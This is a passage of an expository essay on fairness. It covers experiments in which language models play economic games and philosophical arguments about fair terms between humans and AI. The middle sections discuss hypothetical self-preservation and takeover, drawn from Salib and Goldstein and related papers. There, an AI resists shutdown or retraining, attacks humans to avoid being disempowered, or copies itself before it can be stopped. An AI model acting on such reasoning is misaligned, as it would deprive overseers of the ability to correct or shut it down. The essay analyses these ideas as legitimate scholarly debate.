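Every model behaved differently when the units changed, and Grok went from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating. Human cooperation also changes with the size of the stakes, though usually only modestly. With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, which Han and colleagues could not explain. One possible reason is that the prompt described a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" might mean helping the police.

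The prompt's language mattered too, since for each model, changing the units shifted cooperation about twice as much in some of the five languages as in others. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts stated penalties and then told the player to maximize its reward, so some of this difference may come from the instructions rather than the language. Either way, results from one set of numbers in one language are not enough to call a model cooperative.

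### Paying when there is nothing to save

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game that separates fair sharing from habit more clearly. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a probability the players know in advance.

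If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 units unless disaster strikes, in which case each loses everything. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, contributing nothing leaves each player with 36 units on average, so the group does better to keep its money. At 90 percent, the average is only 4, so the group does better to meet the target. The two options are worth the same at 50 percent. At zero risk, contributing only destroys money.

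Six copies of the same model played together. The standard prompt called the pool a "climate account" and specified that the group "must" reach the target, but didn't give the player a goal of its own. Another version used neutral wording and specified that only the player's own cash mattered. The table gives the average total contribution per player.

| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Own cash is the goal, no risk | Own cash is the goal, 10% risk | Own cash is the goal, 90% risk |
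|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the standard prompt, four of the five models paid about as much at zero risk as at any other level. Concern for the other players can't explain this, since nobody gained. Neutral wording alone made little difference. The models may have treated reaching the target as their task, which would be a reasonable guess for an assistant whose goal was unclear. Adding one sentence about cash then stopped Claude and Gemini from paying at zero risk. They still paid in full at a 10 percent risk, though a very cautious player might do the same.

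Models also kept contributing after the result was certain. When its partners always contributed the maximum, Grok paid another 16.2 units on average after that point. The prompt did not show the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain some of these payments.

Equal division of the burden was also fragile. Gemini players nearly always paid exactly 2 per round, and groups of six always reached the target. Qwen players usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen player replaced one of the six Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

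In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donor game. Each agent could give resources to another, and successful agents passed their strategies on to a new generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and groups of GPT-4o did not, but both models are now obsolete. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study, whose authors include Vallinder and Hughes, in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted between individuals and stayed cooperative when it acted between groups.

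One result in the collective-risk study resembles the inner conflict that Soares described. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly whether paying or keeping the money was worth more, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions in the game hardly did. If a more reflective model noticed this mismatch, it could resolve it by following the calculation or by keeping the habit of sharing.

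There are some hints that calculation would override a sense of fairness. Tak and colleagues found that models which reason before answering come closer to maximizing their expected gain, and Huynh and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models contributed less to a common fund. But thinking longer about one game is a much smaller change than revising one's values, so Soares's claim about reflection remains largely untested.

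### Recall or disposition

Many textbooks, articles and websites describe the ultimatum game, usually adding that people offer 40 to 50 percent and often refuse less than 20. A language model that offers half may therefore be reproducing text from its training data. Half is also the most obvious number, so a model could choose it without considering fairness. Recall of human averages can't be the whole explanation, since Llama gave 46.4 percent in a different game, where people give about 28. Llama may instead have learned which answer readers approve of.

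A better test would change the rules so that the familiar answer is no longer the fair one. Suppose a dictator has 100 units and each unit he gives away changes in value on the way to the recipient:

| Each unit given becomes | Familiar even split | Gift that leaves both with the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50 | 50 |
| 4 units | 50 | 20 |
| 1/4 unit | 50 | 80 |

A model recalling the standard game should tend to give 50 in every row, while one that favors equal outcomes should give 50, 20 and 80. Zhang and colleagues used the same multipliers of 4 and 1/4, but they were testing whether altering the model's internal activity would still change how much it gave.

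Economists have also written about games with multipliers, so the test should not be recognizable as one. The model could divide computing time between two customers whose programs run at different speeds, with no mention of a game. A model with a real disposition toward fairness should produce equal outcomes here too, and its answers should not depend on the units or the language.

Researchers could also train two otherwise identical models, removing every description of these games from the training text of one. If both divided things equally, memory of the games could not be the reason. The model that never saw the games might still have learned to share from novels, advice columns and arguments about housework, but children also learn rules about sharing from other people.

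Finally, the model would have to lose something by dividing fairly. A language model loses nothing when it gives away imaginary dollars. If trainers rewarded an agent for completing its own customer's work, however, it would lose part of that reward whenever it gave a fair share of computing time to someone else's work. The trainers could then watch whether it kept sharing as training continued.

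## Fair terms between humans and AI systems of unequal power

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist, or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humans should treat them gently, out of kindness, but would owe them no justice. In his view, the creatures also could not own anything, because they would keep their belongings only as long as humans let them.

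Hume argued that rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who need one another's restraint. A master with nothing to fear from a creature gains nothing by accepting such rules. Hume thought humans already stand in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans' great advantage over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. People who think they have nothing to fear from a creature may therefore be wrong, and they have an interest in not finding out, because the belief frees them from the rules of justice.

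### Justice between near equals

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed some plain facts about humans that give every society a reason to have rules against violence and theft. One is approximate equality. People differ in strength and cleverness, but nobody can dominate all the others for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept mutual restraint. Hart contrasted people with states, which are so unequal in power that sanctions against a strong offender may fail. Approximate equality may not hold between humans and an AI system that runs in thousands of copies and doesn't have to sleep.

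In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of bargaining on mutual advantage. Each party starts from what it could get alone and claims the most it could gain by cooperating. Both then concede the same fraction of that gain. With fish, this means splitting the gain equally, so Binmore's owner, who could catch four fish alone, and his deckhand, who could catch none, would again go home with seven and three. Gauthier doesn't let either party improve its starting point by making the other worse off, so the owner can't get better terms by first stealing the deckhand's nets.

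Under a morality of mutual advantage, someone who adds little gets little. Suppose an AI system could catch 100 fish alone, a man could catch one, and together they could catch 101.2. If they split the extra 0.2 equally, the man gets 1.1 fish. If he adds nothing, there is no surplus to divide. Gauthier accepted that such a morality leaves out animals and people born with severe disabilities.

Hume's argument currently favours humans. A company can copy, retrain or delete a language model without asking it, and the model can do little to prevent this. Many models contribute a great deal, but contributors gain bargaining power only if they can withhold what they contribute. If AI systems someday become more powerful than humans, the same argument will favour them, and humans will be able to hope for kindness but not justice. Anyone who now relies on this argument to deny that AI systems could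 have any claims should be prepared for AI systems to use it against humans.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejected the argument in both directions. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argued that theories of this kind conflate who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. A man with a severe mental disability may be unable to bargain with anyone, but others can still make rules for his benefit, and he has a claim to them. In her view, such claims rest on a creature's dignity and on what it needs to live a decent life for its kind, so she extends justice to animals too.

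Nussbaum's view fits what most people think about the deckhand with the injured back, that it would still be wrong for his crewmates to rob him once he can no longer fish or fight. Her view also gives humans a claim on AI systems, however weak humans become. Whether an AI system has a claim on humans depends, on her view, on whether its life can go well or badly for it, and nobody yet knows how to establish that. But her theory concerns what the strong owe the weak, and gives no reason to expect that the strong will meet those obligations.

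### A trade instead of a war

Rules based on mutual advantage are most likely to work while each side can both hurt and help the other. Salib and Goldstein (2026) focus mainly on that situation in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They set aside AI systems that humans can reliably control, which they think include today's, and systems strong enough to reliably overpower humanity. That leaves systems of roughly human ability that have some goals their owners don't share and would take a real risk by fighting humans.

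The law now treats an AI system as its owner's property. Suppose a system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent. The owner has good reason to switch the old system off, and the system has reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once it is off. The owner would get all the benefit of the replacement, but other people would bear much of the risk, because the old system might also attack anyone likely to side with the owner.

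Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game. Each side either ignores the other or attacks, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Retraining an AI system or switching it off counts as an attack by humans.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The order of these payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma, whatever their exact values. Attacking brings a side 5,000 instead of 3,000 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if its opponent is hostile. Both sides therefore attack, and each ends up with 1,000. New punishments for AI systems would hardly help, because a system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose.

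In the model, a law against arbitrarily switching off AI systems can prevent conflict, but the remedy is fragile. The law works as a gift. Humans go on exploiting the AI, but they leave it 1,500 of the 5,000 that a one-sided victory is worth. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, so it does better by obeying. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided victory were worth only 3,999, there wouldn't be enough for both, because the AI would still need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000.

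The AI would also have to believe that the gift will continue. Humans might withdraw a right that burdens them every year, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger and thought it safer to strike first. Salib and Goldstein compare this motive to Sparta's fear of a rising Athens, which Thucydides blamed for the Peloponnesian War.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. They illustrate the value of contracts with an ordinary sale, in which the buyer might take the goods without paying or the seller might take the money without delivering:

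| What buyer and seller do | Without an enforceable contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither keeps the bargain | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one keeps it | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Both keep it | 3 each | 3 each |

Humans might give an AI system computing power to use for its own goals in return for, say, a cure for a deadly cancer. Without a contract, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so they never trade. A contract lets the victim sue. The cheat then has to pay compensation, and the lawsuit uses up some of the gain, so both sides prefer to keep the bargain.

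No contract could prevent the war itself, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. But billions of small deals might make peace too valuable to give up. Suppose trade raises each side's payoff for peace from 3,000 to 6,000. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 5,000, so neither side gains by starting a war. With these numbers, however, each side still does better by attacking if the other attacks, so each must also trust the other not to start a war.

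*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes this situation as an assurance game, which has one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. In its model, peace can last only if the AI would lose by turning on a human who trusts it. If the AI would gain, the human foresees the attack and shuts it down first, and both sides lose the gains from cooperating. Trade can therefore make peace possible but not certain, and a rumour of an attack could still start a war.

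Peace on these terms need not be fair. In the sale, the goods are worth 6 to the buyer, who pays 3. At a price of 4.9, the buyer would gain only 1.1 and the seller 4.9. Both would still do better than the 1 they each get without a deal, and a court would enforce the contract. The price will tend to favour whichever side can more easily do without a deal, as it does between boat owners and deckhands. Contract rights address the danger of violence, but a society that also wanted fair prices would need further measures, such as a minimum wage or limits on monopoly.

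### Rights and the off-switch

Supporters of AI rights disagree about how far those rights should go. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should own its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the computers it needs to exist. The paper compares this ownership to a person's right to bodily integrity, which nobody can sell or give away. It argues that very capable systems would stay loyal to such an arrangement, partly because the law would protect them from each other as well as from humans.

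Taken literally, such a right would forbid humans to switch off a system that had become dangerous, and some people reject AI rights for this reason. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) draws on human-rights law to reply that a legal system can balance an AI's rights against people's safety and require a fair procedure before a shutdown. It also argues that an off-switch would be at least as safe and workable under these rules as it is when the law treats AI systems as mere objects.

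Human law works somewhat like this, since the police can arrest a dangerous man who has rights, and a court can hear his case afterwards. The comparison is weaker for a system that could copy itself before officials finished the paperwork. The procedure would have to let humans stop the system before any hearing, and they would have to store it intact so that a court could order its release. The AI system would then have to trust the court, much as it would have to trust humans to keep any other promise.

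### What humans could still sell

Peace that depends on trade lasts only while humans have something to sell, and reciprocity with AI systems has the same limit. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to remain useful longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse at every task can be worth trading with if the other side's time is valuable enough.

Suppose an AI system can catch 100 fish or mend ten nets in an hour, while a man can catch two fish or mend one net. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten fish for each net it mends, while he gives up only two. If it gives him six fish for each net he mends, he gets six fish an hour instead of two, and the AI has four more fish per net than if it had done the mending itself.

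Comparative advantage ensures that a better worker can profit from hiring a worse one, though people often assume otherwise. But it doesn't determine how the two sides split the profit, so it guarantees much less than humans would want. Any price between two and ten fish leaves both sides better off, so the AI might pay 2.1 and keep nearly all the gain.

It doesn't guarantee a living either. In the example the AI's time is scarce, so mending a net means catching fewer fish. But software is easy to copy. If the AI's owner could run another copy that used one fish's worth of electricity to mend each net, nobody would pay the man more than one fish per net. He would do better to go back to catching two fish an hour, and that might not feed his family. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest while computing power is scarce enough that every hour of AI work has a more valuable use.

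The man also needs somewhere to fish. An AI that can catch 100 fish an hour has a reason to want the fishing ground for itself, and if it takes the ground, he has neither fish nor wages. Comparative advantage shows that trading with him can be better than leaving him alone, but not that it is better than robbing him. That depends on how much the AI would lose by fighting, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful system might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

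Humans might still live on what they own, such as land, power stations and shares in companies, if AI systems respected property. *Against Coercion* suggests that AI systems might do so because each would want its own property to be safe. A court that let one AI rob a human might let another AI rob the first. But a group can protect its members' property and exploit everyone else. The Spartans upheld law among themselves for centuries while they lived off the helots' labor. AI systems could similarly have courts that worked well for them but that humans couldn't use.

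### Whether fairness applies to things people make

Some people who think about AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals humans want them to have, reject the idea of fair terms with AI. They argue from evolutionary psychology that a sense of fairness evolved as a compromise between beings who each had their own interests and couldn't redesign one another. A boat owner has to offer a deckhand something because he can't make the deckhand want nothing. But people could, at least in principle, build an AI that cares only about human welfare. They conclude that such an AI would be a tool, like a beaver's dam, and that treating it as a partner with claims of its own would be a category error.

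Mistakenly granting AI systems rights would also be dangerous, because those rights might prevent people from correcting a system whose goals turned out to be wrong. On this account, people who had evolved alongside well-aligned machines would find the idea of AI rights as confused as the idea of rights for a stone axe.

Whether fairness applies to a mind depends on how it came about, not what it is made of. A digital copy of a human brain would have human interests that evolved in the ordinary way, so fairness would apply to it. Fairness would also apply to AI systems that people had allowed to breed and compete in the open, because selection would have given them interests of their own.

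The hard case is a system that people have tried and failed to align. Language models, for example, may have picked up human self-interest from their training text. People who hold the category-error view can accept that dealing fairly with such a system makes sense while it is about as capable as a human, but they expect a much more capable one to outmanoeuvre any humans who tried to ally with it. This is close to Salib and Goldstein's view, since they assume that nobody knows how to align AI reliably. The disagreement is mostly about whether alignment will succeed, which evolutionary theory can't settle.

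The view also has less force against contract rights than against moral ones. Companies have no feelings or genes, but they can own property and sign contracts because this is useful to people. Salib and Goldstein defend AI rights on the same ground, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Someone who thinks an AI has no moral claims could still want it to have a bank account if that made it less likely to attack people.

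Suppose, though, that alignment succeeds and an AI wants only to serve. In one of Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide* novels, a talking animal wants the diners at a restaurant to eat it. Supporters of the category-error view think that a well-aligned AI should resemble this animal, and that the animal makes people uneasy only because evolution never produced anything like it.

*The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* takes the opposite position, arguing that people can wrong a robot companion by exploiting it, even if the robot keeps its autonomy and society benefits. It also discusses work by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think artificial beings should be free to explore values that humans don't share. If they are right, designing a mind so that it never asks for anything may be part of the wrong. The animal's cheerful consent would then prove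 little, because its breeders bred it to consent.

That objection matters only if the machine has interests that someone can harm. The category-error view is meant as practical advice, but even if ignoring a creature's suffering is adaptive, that doesn't make it right. People who are unsure whether an old AI system has interests could store it instead of deleting it. Storage is cheap, keeps the system harmless, and leaves the question open.

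### Adding fair machines to a human population

AI systems might also affect how fairly humans treat one another. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) explore this in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, using a version of the ultimatum game with fixed roles. Their model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. A proposer offers either half of the money or a tenth, and a receiver either insists on half or accepts anything. Humans occasionally compare incomes with someone in the same role and may copy that player's strategy, while the AI players always keep the same strategy.

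Without AI players, the humans mostly settle on low offers and receivers who accept them. Song and colleagues then add AI players of different kinds. The last column gives the number they report is necessary to make both groups of humans fair under the strongest selection, when people almost never copy anyone who earns less than they do:

| AI players | What they do | Number necessary |
|---|---|---|
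| Strict receivers | Refuse anything below half | About 58 |
| Generous proposers | Offer half to everyone | No number is enough |
| Discriminating proposers | Offer half only to receivers who would refuse less | About 8 |

Machines that make generous offers fail to spread fairness because they don't change which strategies earn the most. A human proposer who offers a tenth to people who will accept it keeps 90 percent, so he has no reason to copy a machine that keeps 50. Receivers who accept anything get half from the generous machines, just as those who insist on half do, and they also collect a tenth from everyone else, so receivers gain nothing by becoming stricter.

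Strict receivers make low offers less profitable. A proposer who offers half always keeps 50 percent. If all 100 humans accept a tenth and 100 machines refuse it, that offer succeeds half the time, and the proposer averages 45 percent. Once most proposers have switched to offering half, human receivers lose nothing by insisting on half.

By this arithmetic, though, low offers earn less than offers of half only when there are more than 80 strict machines. With 58 machines and 100 compliant humans, a proposer who makes low offers still averages 57 percent. Offering half can then spread only if many people in turn copy someone who earns less, and under the strongest selection, a person who compares themselves with a lower earner copies them only about one time in a thousand. The figure of 58 describes where the simulated population spends its time in the very long run, so a government couldn't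 use it to estimate how many machines would change people's behaviour within a lifetime.

When selection is weak, a single strict receiver is enough. People then copy one another almost at random and occasionally copy the machine. Because the machine never copies anyone, its behavior slowly spreads. This result depends on people being as willing to imitate a machine as they are to imitate another person.

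The discriminating proposers look like the most efficient option because so few are needed. They put compliant receivers at a disadvantage by offering a tenth to anyone who would accept it and half only to those who would refuse a tenth. Song and colleagues assume that these machines know in advance what each receiver will accept, but acknowledge that real systems would make mistakes.

A more serious problem is that a purely selfish machine with the same knowledge would behave the same way, because it too would offer each receiver the least he would take. In the model, everyone learns to demand half as a result. In real life, a man with hungry children can't always copy a neighbour who turns down low wages, and the machine would go on paying him a tenth. It is hard to call an AI fair if it pays people according to how little they will accept, even if it makes the average offer fairer.

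No version of the model can show that AI systems will be fair, because Song and colleagues program the strict and generous machines to be fair and never let them learn anything else. The model also provides little insight into who would pay for these machines. A strict machine that bargains for a deckhand costs him a tenth of the money every time it refuses a low offer, and he would do better if other deckhands bought strict machines and he didn't.

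The machines would enforce other standards equally well. If they rejected anything below 40 percent, proposers could offer 40 percent and keep 60, and lower offers would stop being profitable once there were more than 50 machines, rather than more than 80. Whoever sets the machines' minimum therefore decides what counts as fair, and terms that favour proposers take fewer machines to enforce than equal terms.

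### How people treat machines

In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues tested whether people in the United States would take advantage of a cooperative machine. In their trust game, the first player could take a safe 30 points for each player or trust the second. If trusted, the second player could choose 70 points each, or 100 for himself and nothing for the first player. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reports that 75 percent of second players returned a human's trust, but only 34 percent returned a machine's. In a prisoner's dilemma, 49 percent cooperated with a human and 36 percent with a machine.

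Participants expected machines to cooperate as often as humans did, so distrust doesn't seem to explain the difference. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, sharing is better than taking all 100 points if β, which measures discomfort at being ahead, is greater than 0.3. Many participants apparently felt that much discomfort at being ahead of a person but not of a machine.

This only superficially resembles Hume's account, with machines as the creatures who can't make their resentment felt. Each pair played only once, so a human partner couldn't retaliate either, yet most people still shared with the human. They must have responded to something other than power. Perhaps they thought that a human could feel cheated or use the money.

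The use of money is a weakness in much of this research. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a survey of 160 experiments in which 82 percent of the instructions didn't explain what would happen to a machine's earnings. People who withheld money from a machine may have concluded that it had nothing to spend it on. In another experiment they describe, people gave 39 percent of their money to a human and 16 percent to a machine, which is fairly generous given how little use a machine has for money.

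Exploiting machines isn't universal either. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the same two games as the 604 Americans in the earlier study. The Japanese participants cooperated with machines as much as with humans, and they felt much the same about exploiting either. The Americans felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Both samples came from online marketplaces for paid tasks, and two countries are too few to reveal the cause of the difference. Still, the result suggests that upbringing and custom affect whether people treat machines fairly, which counts against a fixed human instinct either to treat them fairly or to exploit them.

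An AI system that acts for a person is a different case, because a human gets the money. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples in Britain and the United States to rate how appropriate various choices were. They paid participants extra for guessing the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of.

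The 1,153 British participants rated eleven ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. They rated an equal split most appropriate, whether a person chose the division or handed the decision to a language model. But they gave eight of the eleven divisions, including the equal one, lower ratings when the model chose them. People apparently wanted the same division from the model as from a person, but disliked having the model decide.

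The 1,505 American participants thought it more appropriate for a person to refuse an ultimatum game offer from a language model than the same offer from a human. The difference was clear only for offers of more than half, so resentment of low offers from machines can't be the whole explanation. Participants rated a language model's refusals of human offers about the same as a person's.

This fits the preference for strict receivers that Song and colleagues reported, though people can approve of a machine's refusal without copying it. They might disapprove less of a deckhand who used an AI to turn down bad offers than of an owner who used one to make them.
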